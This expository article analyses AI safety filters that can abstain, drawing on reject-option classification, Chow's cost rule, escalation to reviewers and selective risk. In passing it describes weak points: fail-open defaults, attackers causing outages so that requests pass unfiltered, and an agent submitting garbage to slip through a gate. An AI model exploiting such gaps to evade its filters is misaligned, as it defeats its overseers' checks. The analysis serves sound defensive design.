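# Selective classification and the reject option as a model for safety filters that abstain

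## What an abstaining safety filter is, and four ways to count its abstentions

A safety filter labels an input, output or action of an AI system as harmful or benign and acts on the label. Companies put these filters around language models because a model's own training does not stop every harmful request or answer. Most filters are classifiers, programs that learned from labelled examples to sort items into classes. An ordinary classifier has to pick a class every time, but some filters can abstain, which means they return no label. Engineers have worked on classifiers that can abstain since the 1950s, under the name "classification with a reject option", and much of what they worked out applies to safety filters. In that literature, to "reject" an item means to leave it undecided, not to block it.

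When a filter abstains on a request, the deployed system still has to do something with that request. The handling rule determines whether the system blocks it, passes it, or escalates it to another decider, such as a larger model, a human reviewer or the user. Developers often set this rule in a line of configuration, and it can matter more than the quality of the classifier. Changing the rule alone can quadruple the share of harmful requests that get through.

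### What a filter does, and what a certificate adds

Microsoft, whose Foundry platform hosts AI models and agents for other companies, calls its filters guardrails. Each guardrail is a set of controls, and each control specifies a risk to look for, a point at which to scan and a response. A control can scan the user's prompt, a tool call that an agent is about to make, what the tool sends back, or the final output. The response is either to annotate the item or to annotate and block it. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a blocked prompt returns an error instead of an answer, and a blocked answer comes back empty or, if the system was streaming it, stops partway.

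Timing matters more when a filter checks actions. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) distinguishes a pre-action denial, which stops the action, from a post-action denial, which lets the action run and withholds the result. If an agent deletes a database, a filter that inspects only what the tool returns can hide the confirmation but cannot undo the deletion.

Some filters come with a certificate, a proof that the classifier's label cannot change under a stated set of changes to the input. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual form, in which the certificate supplies a certified radius and every input within that distance of the original input gets the same label.

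For text, a natural set of changes is extra words, since attackers often disguise a harmful prompt by adding a string to it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) covers this case with a procedure named erase-and-check, which deletes tokens (words or pieces of words) from a prompt, up to a set limit. It runs an ordinary filter on the full prompt and on each shortened version, and labels the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker appends a string no longer than the limit to a harmful prompt, one of the shortened versions is the original prompt. Erase-and-check therefore catches at least as large a share of harmful prompts under this attack as the filter catches without it, whatever method the attacker used to find the string.

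A certificate guarantees that a filter's label is stable, not that it is correct, so a filter that wrongly labels a prompt benign may still have a valid certificate for that label. A filter with certificates also need not abstain; erase-and-check, for example, always returns a label. Abstentions arise when the designer allows the filter to answer only if it has a certificate, or only if its confidence is high enough.

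### Why a filter abstains

The most obvious cause of abstention is ambiguous evidence. *CorrectGuard* (2026), for example, uses a second model to estimate how likely each of a guardrail's decisions is to be correct, and withholds the decision when the estimate falls below a threshold. The ambiguity may also lie in the policy rather than in the item. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a family of filters that label content safe, unsafe or controversial. Content is controversial if its harmfulness depends on context or on whose rules apply. To build training examples of such content, the Qwen Team trained one model to be stricter and another to be looser, ran both on data that neither had seen, and marked the items on which they disagreed as controversial. Although "controversial" is a label, it works as an abstention because the operator still has to decide whether to let the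 content through.

A filter that answers only with a certificate also abstains when the proof fails, which can happen even when the label is stable. Jin and colleagues note that the deterministic methods conservatively over-approximate what a neural network does. These methods work with a set of possible outputs larger than the real one, and the extra outputs may include one with a different label. Such an abstention may be due more to the proof technique than to the request.

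The abstention rate can also depend on how much computation the classifier uses. Jin and colleagues certify their classifier by adding random noise to many copies of an input, classifying each copy and taking the majority label. If the majority isn't clear enough, the classifier abstains. They used it to pick out high-risk patients from insurance records. At the strongest noise setting, it abstained on 8.12% of records with 1,000 noisy copies per record, and on 3.63% with 5,000. The model and the noise were the same, so the extra computation removed more than half of the abstentions.

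A crash or timeout is a cruder form of running out of budget, and deciding when it counts as an abstention takes some care. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes gates that check an AI agent's work and return pass, reject, or incapacity, which means the gate could not assess the work. A gate may return incapacity only when the call to it is malformed or when a file from a fixed set is missing or unreadable. Empty or garbled work does not qualify, because the paper treats "there was nothing to check" as an answer. This rule also stops an agent from getting through the gate by submitting garbage when the system passes abstentions.

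### Two true classes, three outputs

An ordinary filter blocks or passes an item that is either harmful or benign, so it has four possible outcomes. Abstention adds two more, one for harmful items and one for benign items. Medical statisticians have faced the same problem with inconclusive tests. In *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023) recommend laying out the results before any analysis. They point to a six-cell table that Simel and colleagues proposed for this purpose, with separate cells for positive, negative and inconclusive results in patients with and without the disease.

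Here is that table for an invented filter that receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

| True class | Block | Pass | Abstain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| Benign | 99 | 9,405 | 396 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,410 | 411 | 10,000 |

Three rates describe how the whole system performs, meaning the filter together with its handling rule and whoever decides the escalated items. The miss rate is the share of all harmful items that the system lets through. The false-block rate is the share of all benign items that it blocks. The review load is the share of all items that it escalates.

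For a filter that always answers, the miss rate and the false-block rate can be measured directly on a test set. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) measured them for Llama-Guard-3-8B, a content filter from Meta that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe". On a curated set of violations, the filter missed 15% and wrongly blocked 9% of the benign items. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that an agent reads, it missed 46% at a false-block rate of 10%. These rates depend heavily on the test set, but they are complete because the filter decided every item. The invented filter has no miss rate yet because 15 of its 100 harmful requests are still waiting for a decision.

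### The same filter, counted four ways

| Treatment of the 411 abstentions | Harmful requests stopped | Benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Count as blocks | (80 + 15) / 100 = 95% | (99 + 396) / 9,900 = 5% |
| Count as passes | 80 / 100 = 80% | 99 / 9,900 = 1% |
| Drop from the count | 80 / 85 = 94.1% | 99 / 9,504 = 1.04% |
| Escalate to a reviewer who stops 90% of the harmful and blocks 5% of the benign | (80 + 13.5) / 100 = 93.5% | (99 + 19.8) / 9,900 = 1.2% |

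In the first two rows, moving from passing to blocking stops 15 more harmful requests and blocks 396 more benign ones, or about 26 benign requests for each harmful one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss, a false block and an abstention each do. C. K. Chow addressed the same question with the rule he worked out for character-reading machines.

Real products make this choice in a setting that few users see. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* uses the standard security terms for when a filter breaks: a fail-closed policy denies the action and a fail-open policy permits it. Microsoft's content filter fails open. If it is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered, and the only sign is an error message in one field of the response, which the customer's software has to check. OpenAI's guardrails library offers a choice. By default, a guardrail that cannot run, for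 example because its configuration names a model that does not exist, reports that nothing triggered it, and the conversation continues. A strict mode raises an exception instead. OpenAI calls the permissive default "fail-safe", which readers could easily mistake for fail-closed.

The Qwen Team's results show how much this choice can change a published score. Its report gives each filter two scores on every benchmark, a strict one that counts controversial items as unsafe and a loose one that counts them as safe. The scores are F1 values, which combine the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the filter flags, on a scale up to 100. On ToxicChat, a set of prompts with permissive labels, the largest filter scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, whose labels follow a stricter policy, it scores 91.4 and 76.0. The report's headline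 average of 90.0 for English prompts uses the better mode's score on each of the seven benchmarks, as a note under the table states. Using one mode throughout gives an average of 86.2 for strict and 86.3 for loose. Both are slightly below the 87.0 average of PolyGuard, another filter in the same table, which has only one mode.

The team can reasonably argue that benchmarks disagree about policy, and that an operator who knows its own policy can set the mode to match. But the better mode in the table was chosen by its test score, and an operator without its own labelled data cannot choose that way.

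Escalation is the only row with a review load, at 411 requests in 10,000. About one in 27 of these is harmful, and the reviewer lets through 1.5 of the 15 harmful requests on average, which brings the miss rate to 6.5%. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) sets a rule of this type for AI agents. Each guard on an action returns pass, fail or unknown, and a fail overrides any other result. An unknown about someone's authority goes to review if the operator has declared a route for it, and an unknown that waiting might resolve puts the action on hold. An unknown never counts as a pass.

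Medicine has one more convention, which gives a lower bound on performance. An intention-to-diagnose analysis counts every inconclusive result as an error, either a miss if the patient has the disease or a false alarm if not. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* scores ChatGPT this way on 300 pelvic masses, 155 malignant and 145 benign, and then repeats the analysis without the inconclusive answers. Under this convention, the invented filter would stop 80% of harmful requests and block 5% of benign ones. Blocking every abstention or passing every abstention would not produce both figures. Only a reviewer who decided every abstention wrongly would, so any real system will do at least as well.

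### What dropping the abstentions assumes

The third row scores the filter only on the requests it answered. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* does this on purpose. It labels an action "unevaluated" when the system reached no verdict, and leaves it out of the denominator rather than counting it as compliant or as a violation. The motive is sound, since a crash is not evidence of compliance. But the method is not neutral, because leaving out the undecided items gives the same score as assuming the filter would have done equally well on them.

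Take all the items of one true class, say the harmful ones. Let the filter block $B$ of them, pass $P$ and abstain on $A$, so that there are $N = B + P + A$ in total. Write $c = (B+P)/N$ for the share answered and $q = B/(B+P)$ for the share blocked among the answered. Dropping abstentions reports $q$. Now let someone decide the abstained items and block a share $r$ of them. The system as a whole then blocks

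$$\frac{B + rA}{N} = c\,q + (1-c)\,r .$$

If $r = q$, the right-hand side is $q$. Dropping abstentions therefore gives the score the system would have if someone decided the abstained items as well as the filter decided the answered ones. If the filter abstains at all, no other value of $r$ gives that score, because the system's true figure minus the reported one is $(1-c)(r-q)$. The same proof works for benign items, and for error rates in place of block rates.

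The other three rows use the same formula with different values of $r$. Blocking sets $r$ to 1 and passing sets it to 0. The reviewer in the example sets it to 0.9 for harmful requests and 0.05 for benign ones. The filter abstained on 15% of harmful requests, so the gap is 0.15 × (0.900 − 0.941), which lowers the reported 94.1% to the true 93.5%. It abstained on 4% of benign requests, so the gap is 0.04 × (0.0500 − 0.0104), which raises the reported 1.04% to the true 1.2%. Both gaps are small because the reviewer is fairly accurate and the filter abstains on few requests. Under a fail-open rule, the reported figure for harmful requests would still be 94.1%, but the true figure would be 80%.

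The assumption $r = q$ is strong because the abstained items are usually the hard ones. It requires a reviewer to do as well on those items as the filter did on the easier ones it decided. Stahlmann and colleagues describe a similar problem in medical testing. Patients with in-between results are often those in whom the disease has not fully developed, so an analysis that leaves them out keeps the clear cases and may overstate the test's accuracy. Stahlmann and colleagues also report that 40% of studies of coronary artery CT scans left out missing or inconclusive results.

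The assumption holds in one situation, when the filter abstains for reasons unrelated to the content, as in a random outage. The abstained items are then a fair sample of all the items, and the filter would decide them about as well as the rest if it ran again later. Dropping them gives a fair estimate of what the filter does when it works, but leaves out what the system did during the outage, which under Microsoft's rule was to let everything through. The assumption stops holding if an attacker learns to cause the outages, because they are then no longer random.

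Simel and colleagues proposed a check that helps here: compare the odds of an inconclusive result in people with the disease and in people without it. In the invented example the odds are 15 to 85 among harmful requests and 396 to 9,504 among benign ones, a ratio of 4.2. Abstentions at random would give a ratio near 1. A ratio of 4.2 means that the abstention is itself a warning sign, and indeed 3.6% of the abstained requests are harmful against 1% overall. (A ratio of 1 would not prove the assumption, since the abstained items could still be harder within each class.)

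Dropping abstentions also makes filters hard to compare. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) defines the accuracy that remains as the probability that an item is correctly classified given that the classifier did not reject it, and points out that very different systems can reach the maximum. A classifier that abstains on all its mistakes and nothing else scores 100%, and so does one that also abstains on many items it would have got right. *Robust hyperspectral image classification with rejection fields* (2015) concludes that this accuracy cannot be used to directly compare two classifiers that reject different fractions of items. The usual remedy is to report coverage, the share of items answered, alongside selective risk, the error rate on those items.

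A single number can score both the answered and the rejected items. The hyperspectral paper uses "classification quality", which counts an item as a success if the classifier answered it correctly or abstained where it would have been wrong. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, lists the same idea as the combined way of scoring, beside scoring only the answered items and scoring only the rejected ones. Applying this measure to a safety filter requires knowing which label the filter would have given had it not abstained, and a filter that timed out may have no such label. The measure also does not account for the handling rule, so an abstention on a harmful request that the filter would have mislabelled counts as a success even if the system then passes the request.

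An operator who knows that the system blocks every abstention, or passes every one, can compute the miss rate and the false-block rate from the six cells without any assumption. If the system escalates abstentions, the operator also needs to measure how the next decider performs on those items. Dropping abstentions from the count requires a reason to believe that $r = q$. Published evaluations of filters often report neither how abstentions are handled nor how many there were, so readers have to work out from the filter's design when each count is justified.

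## Chow's rule for character readers, applied to safety filters

Blocking 26 benign requests to stop one more harmful one may or may not be worthwhile, depending on how bad each kind of mistake is. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out how to make this kind of tradeoff for character readers in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957). He extended the work in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Both papers are reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

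### A machine that reads cheques

The machine read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. It magnetised each character, ran it past a read head and sampled the electrical signal at several points. In a simple design, each possible character has its own channel, which computes a weighted sum of the samples, and the machine reports the character whose channel gives the largest sum. This would never fail with perfect printing and noiseless circuits, but ink deteriorates and circuits are noisy, so two channels sometimes give nearly equal sums. A designer could guard against misreadings with a rule of thumb, such as rejecting a character whenever the second-largest sum exceeds a fixed fraction of the largest. Chow pointed out that this is not necessarily the best design and set out to find the optimal one.

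Chow assigned a loss to every combination of true character and decision. A correct reading has the smallest loss, a rejection has a larger one, and a misreading usually has a far larger one, because undetected errors were the main worry. Losses can also differ between misreadings. In Chow's example, reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine. The best machine calculates the expected loss of each decision, including rejection, and chooses the decision with the smallest.

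The rule becomes very short if a correct reading costs 0, any misreading costs 1, and a rejection costs $t$. Suppose that, given the signal, the most probable character has probability $m$. If the machine names that character, it is wrong with probability $1-m$, so answering costs $1-m$ on average. Rejecting costs $t$. The machine should therefore reject when $t < 1-m$, which is the same as

$$m < 1 - t .$$

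Under Chow's rule, the machine should answer only when $m$, the probability of the most likely character, is at least $1 - t$. Here $t$ is the extra penalty for a rejection over a correct reading, divided by the extra penalty for a misreading over a correct reading. If a correct reading has no penalty and a rejection has a tenth the penalty of a misreading, the machine should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. With two possible characters, $m$ is never below 1/2, so rejecting never helps if its penalty is at least half that of a misreading.

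Chow also proved that no other rule with the same reject rate makes fewer errors. The idea is that any other rule must answer some characters with $m$ below the threshold and reject equally many with $m$ above it. Rejecting the first group and answering the second instead keeps the reject rate the same and reduces errors. So the rule is useful even to someone who cannot say how bad a rejection is compared with an error and knows only how many rejections the staff can handle.

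### Getting the error rate from the reject rate

The 1970 paper contains a result that looks odd at first: the machine's error rate follows from its reject rate alone. Let $R(t)$ be the share of characters that the machine rejects when a rejection costs $t$, and $E(t)$ the share of all characters that it misreads. If the cost of rejection rises slightly above some value $s$, the machine accepts a few more characters. For these, $m$ is almost exactly $1-s$, so the machine misreads a share $s$ of them. Adding up these slices from 0 to $t$ gives

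$$E(t) = -\int_0^t s\,dR(s) = \int_0^t R(s)\,ds - t\,R(t).$$

The minus sign is there because $R$ falls as rejection gets more expensive.

In one of Chow's examples, two characters are equally common, and the machine takes a single measurement. For the first character, the measurement is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the second, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 2.5. Only measurements between 0.5 and 1, which make up 3/8 of the total, are ambiguous. In that range the first character is twice as likely as the second, so $m = 2/3$. The machine rejects all of these measurements if $t$ is below 1/3 and none of them if $t$ is above 1/3. The reject curve is therefore a rectangle with height 3/8 and width 1/3. Its area, 1/8, is the error rate of a machine that has to answer every time, and we can calculate it without checking any measurement against the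 true character.

Chow thought that calculating the error rate from the rejection rate would save money, because finding a machine's misreadings usually takes human inspection, whereas the machine can count its own rejections. The calculation is accurate only if the assumed probabilities are right, and Chow proposed using it to test them. An engineer can measure the trade-off between errors and rejections on real documents, compare it with the trade-off that the assumed probabilities imply, and revise the assumptions if the two disagree. The same test works on a safety filter. An overconfident filter rejects little, so the formula underestimates its error rate, and a labelled sample of its traffic would show the difference.

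The formula also shows how quickly the benefit of further rejections falls. Lowering $t$ enough to reject one more character removes $t$ errors on average. For example, if two equally common characters have measurements that follow bell curves of the same width, with centres two standard deviations apart, a machine that must answer misreads 15.9% of characters. With $t = 0.1$ it misreads 1.8% but rejects 52%. The first rejections each remove almost half an error on average, and the last remove a tenth, which fits Chow's remark that removing the last errors generally takes excessive rejection.

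Hellman and Raviv (1970) showed in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* that the rule's reject rate is at most the error rate without rejections, divided by $t$, because the machine would have misread each rejected item with probability at least $t$. A classifier that gets 1% of items wrong when it has to answer will reject at most 10% of them at $t = 0.1$. In the example with the rectangle, the reject rate reaches this limit as $t$ approaches 1/3.

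### When a miss costs more than a false block

A safety filter has two classes and two very different mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that an item is harmful, given everything the filter knows about it. Let $M$ be the cost of a miss, $F$ the cost of a false block, and $r$ the cost of an abstention. (In the formula for dropped abstentions, $r$ stood for a share of items; from here on it is a cost.)

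| Action | Cost if harmful | Cost if benign | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | $M$ | 0 | $Mp$ |
| Block | 0 | $F$ | $F(1-p)$ |
| Abstain | $r$ | $r$ | $r$ |

Abstaining is cheaper than passing when $r < Mp$, so when $p$ is above $r/M$. It is cheaper than blocking when $r < F(1-p)$, so when $p$ is below $1 - r/F$. The filter should abstain when both hold:

$$\frac{r}{M} < p < 1 - \frac{r}{F}.$$

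Some value of $p$ satisfies this only if $r/M + r/F < 1$, that is, if $r < MF/(M+F)$. When the two mistakes are equally bad ($M = F$), the rule is Chow's rule for two characters.

Suppose the loss is 100 for a miss, 1 for a false block, and 0.5 for an abstention. The filter should then pass items with a probability of harm below 0.5%, block items above 50%, and abstain in between. If the other two losses stay the same, there is a range where the filter should abstain as long as the loss for an abstention is below 100/101, or about 0.99.

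If the filter cannot abstain, it should block when $F(1-p) < Mp$, which happens when $p$ is above $F/(M+F)$. With the values of $F$ and $M$ used here, this threshold is 1/101, a little under 1%. An item at the threshold has an expected loss of 0.99 whether the filter blocks or passes it, and every other item has a lower expected loss under the better of the two actions. Abstaining is therefore never worthwhile if its loss is above 0.99.

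When a miss is worse than a false block, confidence alone doesn't determine when a filter should abstain. The filter should abstain on an item that is 0.7% likely to be harmful, even though it is 99.3% sure the item is benign, and it should block an item that is 60% likely to be harmful, even though it is less sure about that one. A filter that abstains whenever its confidence falls below one fixed number gets both items wrong, and that rule is right only if a miss and a false block are equally bad. Likewise, a filter that never abstains and blocks at 50% is set up as if letting a harmful request through were no worse than refusing a harmless one.

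The costs are judgements, and $M$, the cost of a miss, is usually the hardest to estimate. It affects only the lower limit of the zone. Raising $M$ from 100 to 1,000 moves that limit from 0.5% to 0.05% and leaves the upper limit at 50%. An operator who is unsure about $M$ by a factor of ten will be unsure which low-probability items to pass, but can still decide when to block outright.

### Why only escalation is a third action

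Chow's rejection cost $r$ makes sense because a rejected cheque is handled another way, such as by a clerk who looks at it. For a safety filter, the handling rule determines whether abstaining leads to a similar next step.

If the system blocks every abstention, an abstention has the same consequences as a block, so its expected loss is $F(1-p)$ regardless of the value the designer chose for $r$. If the system passes every abstention, the expected loss is $Mp$. In either case, the third row of the table becomes identical to one of the other two. The filter still reports three labels, but a single threshold separates the two outcomes the user sees.

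In the example, the filter abstains when the probability of harm, $p$, is between 0.5% and 50%. If the system blocks the abstentions, it behaves exactly like an ordinary filter that blocks above 0.5%. If it passes them, it behaves like one that blocks above 50%. The best single threshold is 1/101, so each system makes the wrong decision on items between its own threshold and 1/101. Each wrong decision adds $|101p - 1|$ to the expected loss. This excess is at most 0.495 for a system that blocks its abstentions, on items just above 0.5%, but reaches 49.5 for a system that passes them, on items just below 50%.

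A designer who knows that the system will always block abstentions, or always pass them, should therefore drop the abstention zone and set the threshold at 1/101. There is still good reason to log the filter's scores, because engineers can later label the items that would have fallen in the zone and use them to retrain the filter. Logging does not require a different threshold.

A crashed filter gives no $p$ to compare with a threshold, but the operator can apply the same rule to the group, blocking every item that arrives during a crash if more than 1/101 of them are harmful. If 1% of requests are harmful and crashes happen at random, the expected loss per item is 1.00 for passing and 0.99 for blocking, so the two are almost equal. If attackers can cause the crashes, the harmful share rises and blocking is clearly better. The same test works for failed proofs if someone has measured how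 often items without a certificate are harmful.

Escalation differs from a fixed block or a fixed pass because the next decider can learn something the filter did not know, so the outcome depends on whether the item is actually harmful. Escalating to a decider who flips a coin wouldn't help, because the expected loss of a coin flip lies between that of blocking and that of passing, and so is never below the lower of the two. Asking the user, or holding an action until more evidence arrives, can count as escalation in this sense if the answer or evidence tends to differ between harmful and benign items.

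### A reviewer who makes mistakes

The analysis so far assigns the same loss to every abstention, as if the reviewer always decided correctly. Real reviewers let some harmful items through and block some benign ones, and those mistakes carry the same losses $M$ and $F$ as the filter's own.

Let a review cost $k$, and let the reviewer stop a share $h$ of the harmful items and block a share $b$ of the benign ones. The expected cost of escalating an item is then

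$$k + M(1-h)\,p + F\,b\,(1-p).$$

The first term is the reviewer's time, the second covers harmful items that the reviewer lets through, and the third covers benign items that the reviewer blocks. Comparing this with $Mp$ and $F(1-p)$ gives the new limits. Escalation is the cheapest action when

$$\frac{k+Fb}{Mh+Fb} < p < \frac{F(1-b)-k}{M(1-h)+F(1-b)} .$$

If review costs 0.1 and the reviewer stops 90% of harmful items and blocks 5% of benign ones, the expected cost of escalating is $0.15 + 9.95p$. This is below the expected cost of allowing the item, $100p$, when $p$ exceeds about 0.17%, and below the expected cost of blocking it, $1-p$, when $p$ is less than about 7.8%. The table shows how much the range of $p$ where escalating is best depends on the reviewer, with the review cost fixed at 0.1.

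| Harmful items stopped | Benign items blocked | Escalate from | Escalate up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.10% | 90% |
| 99% | 5% | 0.15% | 44% |
| 90% | 5% | 0.17% | 7.8% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.30% | 1.7% |

With a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful items, the lower limit hardly moves, but the upper limit falls sharply because each miss adds a loss of 100 and the reviewer misses more harmful items among the more suspicious ones. For an item that is 30% likely to be harmful, the expected loss is 0.7 if the system blocks it and about 3.1 if it goes to the reviewer. At these losses, the system should block the most alarming items and send the reviewer only items that look mostly harmless.

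Escalation is worthwhile for some items only if

$$k < \frac{MF}{M+F}\,(h-b).$$

This follows from checking the item at the single threshold, where escalation helps most. The condition is the earlier one on $r$, with the limit multiplied by the reviewer's skill $h-b$, which is how much more often the reviewer stops a harmful item than a benign one. A perfect reviewer has a skill of 1. The reviewer in the example has a skill of 0.85, so review is worthwhile for some items up to a cost of 0.84. A reviewer who, like the coin, stops harmful and benign items equally often has a skill of 0 and is useless at any cost.

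Sending the invented filter's 411 abstentions to this reviewer would have a total cost of about 211, compared with 396 for blocking them all and 1,500 for passing them all. Most of the 211 comes from the 1.5 harmful requests that the reviewer lets through on average, and only 41 comes from the reviewer's time.

The model assumes that $h$ and $b$ are the same for every item, which is probably too optimistic. Harmful items with a low $p$ look benign to the filter, and a reviewer who reads the same text may be misled in the same way. An operator should therefore measure $h$ on escalated items, ideally separately for low and high values of $p$. If the reviewer catches only half of the harmful items with a low $p$, the lower limit rises from 0.17% to 0.30%, and the system should pass some items that it used to escalate.

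### Probabilities that are only estimates

Chow assumed that the statistics of printing and noise were known, though he admitted that a realistic estimate of the noise is usually hard to get. The problem is worse for a safety filter because attackers, unlike printing noise, adapt to the system.

The most common error, and the easiest to repair, is to read a classifier's score as the probability of harm when harmful requests are much rarer in deployment than in training. Developers often train on a set that is half harmful, while perhaps 1% of requests in deployment are. A score of 50% then means that the evidence favours neither class, and the true probability is still 1%. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 on the evidence alone, which a base rate of 1% reduces to a probability of 8.3%. The reviewer's zone, from 0.17% to 7.8% in true probability, corresponds to scores from about 14% to about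 89%. Chow's design computed how well the signal fitted each character in a first stage, then multiplied in the character's frequency and the loss from each mistake in a second, so a change in the frequencies would require new settings only in the second stage.

Other errors have no such formula. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections if the estimated probabilities contain errors. They proposed a separate reject threshold for each class and reported better results on remote-sensing images. This helps, for example, when a filter is overconfident in its "benign" labels. Raising a single confidence threshold would reject more of the wrong "benign" labels, but it would also reject correct "harmful" ones. With two thresholds, the operator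 can raise only the one for "benign".

A filter with unequal costs already has two thresholds, and both should be tuned on labelled data instead of calculated from the costs. This can work even if the scores are very inaccurate as probabilities, because some pair of thresholds reproduces the best rule exactly as long as a higher score always means a higher true probability of harm. No thresholds can fix a score that puts items in the wrong order, such as one that ranks harmful prompts in a rare language below ordinary small talk.

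The plug-in rule uses an estimated probability as if it were the true one. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) cites Radu Herbei and Marten Wegkamp (2006) on whether this rule reaches the optimum as the data grow. In Herbei and Wegkamp's formal treatment of the two-class problem, an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of $d$, with $d$ at most 1/2, so the best rule rejects when the probability lies between $d$ and $1-d$. How fast a learned rule approaches the best one depends on how well the probabilities can be estimated from the data and on how many items lie close to $d$ or $1-d$. Items far from both limits get the right action even from a rough estimate. For an item close to a limit, the wrong action adds little expected loss, because the two actions have nearly the same expected loss there.

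With $M = 100$ and $F = 1$, an estimation error near the lower limit costs a hundred times as much as an equal error near the upper limit. If the filter passes an item when it should have abstained, the extra cost is $Mp - r$, which grows by 1 for every percentage point that $p$ lies above the lower limit. If it blocks an item when it should have abstained, the extra cost is $F(1-p) - r$, which grows by only 0.01 for every percentage point that $p$ lies below the upper limit.

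Probabilities are also hardest to measure at the low end. Suppose a team labels 1,000 items with similar scores and finds 5 harmful ones. The 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 0.16% to 1.2%. This range includes both the single threshold of 1/101 and the point where escalation becomes worthwhile, so the team cannot tell whether to pass such items, escalate them or, if it has no reviewer, block them. Finding out would take several thousand more labels for that band of scores alone.

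### Setting a budget instead of a cost

Many operators would struggle to put a cost on an abstention, but they know how many reviews their staff can do in a day, or what error rate a customer will accept. Franc and colleagues compare three forms of the problem, the first of which is Chow's cost-based form. The second limits selective risk, the error rate among answered items, and maximizes coverage. The third sets a minimum coverage and minimizes selective risk. They prove that the same kind of rule solves all three: choose the label with the lowest expected cost, answer if that cost is below a threshold, and abstain if it is above. The forms differ only in how they set the threshold.

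Items exactly at the threshold may have to be answered or rejected at random. In Chow's rectangle example, 5/8 of the measurements are clear and never lead to an error, and the other 3/8 are ambiguous and lead to an error a third of the time. If the limit on selective risk is 10%, answering only the clear ones gives less coverage than the limit allows, and answering everything gives a risk of 12.5%. The best solution answers a random 5/7 of the ambiguous measurements, which brings selective risk to exactly 10% at a coverage of 89%. The threshold for a single item is then a 33% chance of error, which is higher than the 10% limit because the clear items bring the average down.

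For a filter operator, the equivalence means that every review budget implies a cost per review. If a team can review 2% of traffic and the threshold that produces this load corresponds to $r = 0.02$, the team is acting as if a review cost one fiftieth as much as a false block. If a review costs more than that, the team is reviewing too many items or has set the costs of a miss and a false block too low.

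The equivalence is limited for filters with fallible reviewers, because selective risk ignores what happens to abstained items and all three forms treat every abstention as equally good. With the reviewer who misses 10% of harmful items, some abstentions cost much more than others. If the number of reviews is fixed, the operator should rank items by how much money a review saves, which is the lower of the costs of blocking and passing, minus the cost of escalating. At the costs used here, reviewing an item with a 1% probability of harm saves about 0.74, reviewing one at 7% saves about 0.08, and reviewing one at 20% loses money.

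Selective risk also counts misses and false blocks together. If 1% of requests are harmful, a filter that passes everything has a coverage of 100% and, counting every error equally, a selective risk of 1%. It therefore meets a 1% limit without stopping any harmful requests. Weighting errors by $M$ and $F$ corrects this, but the operator must then set the values they wanted to avoid setting. Franc and colleagues mention an alternative by Hanczar and Dougherty (2008), who maximise coverage while keeping the error rate of each class below its own limit. That is closer to what a filter's operator needs, since misses and false blocks have separate limits, but Franc and colleagues note that the 2008 paper does not work out the form of the best strategy.

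## Image classifiers with a guaranteed error rate, and SelectiveNet

An operator who limits a filter's error rate needs to show that the filter meets the limit. Chow could calculate his machine's error rate because he assumed he knew the statistics of printing and noise. Nobody has such statistics for a neural network, so researchers worked out how to use a sample of labelled data to check whether a network meets a limit. They did most of this work on photographs, and much of it carries over to safety filters.

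### A classifier in two parts

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, called classification with a reject option "selective classification" and described it as a trade of coverage for accuracy. They studied noise-free problems, in which some rule from a known family labels every item correctly. A classifier for such a problem can be perfectly accurate on the items it answers by answering only when all the rules in that family that fit the training data agree on the label. The noise-free assumption doesn't hold for safety filters, because people disagree about which requests are harmful, but later researchers kept the vocabulary.

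A selective classifier is a pair $(f,g)$. The classifier $f$ gives each item $x$ a label. The selection function $g$ gives it a 1 or a 0, and the system returns $f$'s label for a 1 and "don't know" for a 0. Coverage $\phi$ and selective risk $R$ are

$$\phi(f,g)=\mathbb{E}[g(x)],\qquad R(f,g)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\phi(f,g)},$$

where $y$ is the true class and $\ell$ is the loss, usually 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The numerator of $R$ is the share of all items that the classifier answers wrongly. Dividing by coverage turns it into the share of answered items.

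With most selection functions, the classifier answers only if its confidence score is at least a set threshold. Lowering the threshold to admit one more item at a time gives the risk–coverage curve. The ten invented requests below are ranked by a filter's confidence in its own label.

| Confidence | Filter's label | True class | Coverage down to this row | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
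| 0.99 | benign | benign | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.98 | benign | benign | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.97 | harmful | harmful | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | benign | benign | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.92 | benign | harmful | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.88 | benign | benign | 60% | 1 | 16.7% |
| 0.80 | benign | benign | 70% | 1 | 14.3% |
| 0.71 | harmful | harmful | 80% | 1 | 12.5% |
| 0.64 | harmful | benign | 90% | 2 | 22.2% |
| 0.55 | benign | harmful | 100% | 3 | 30% |

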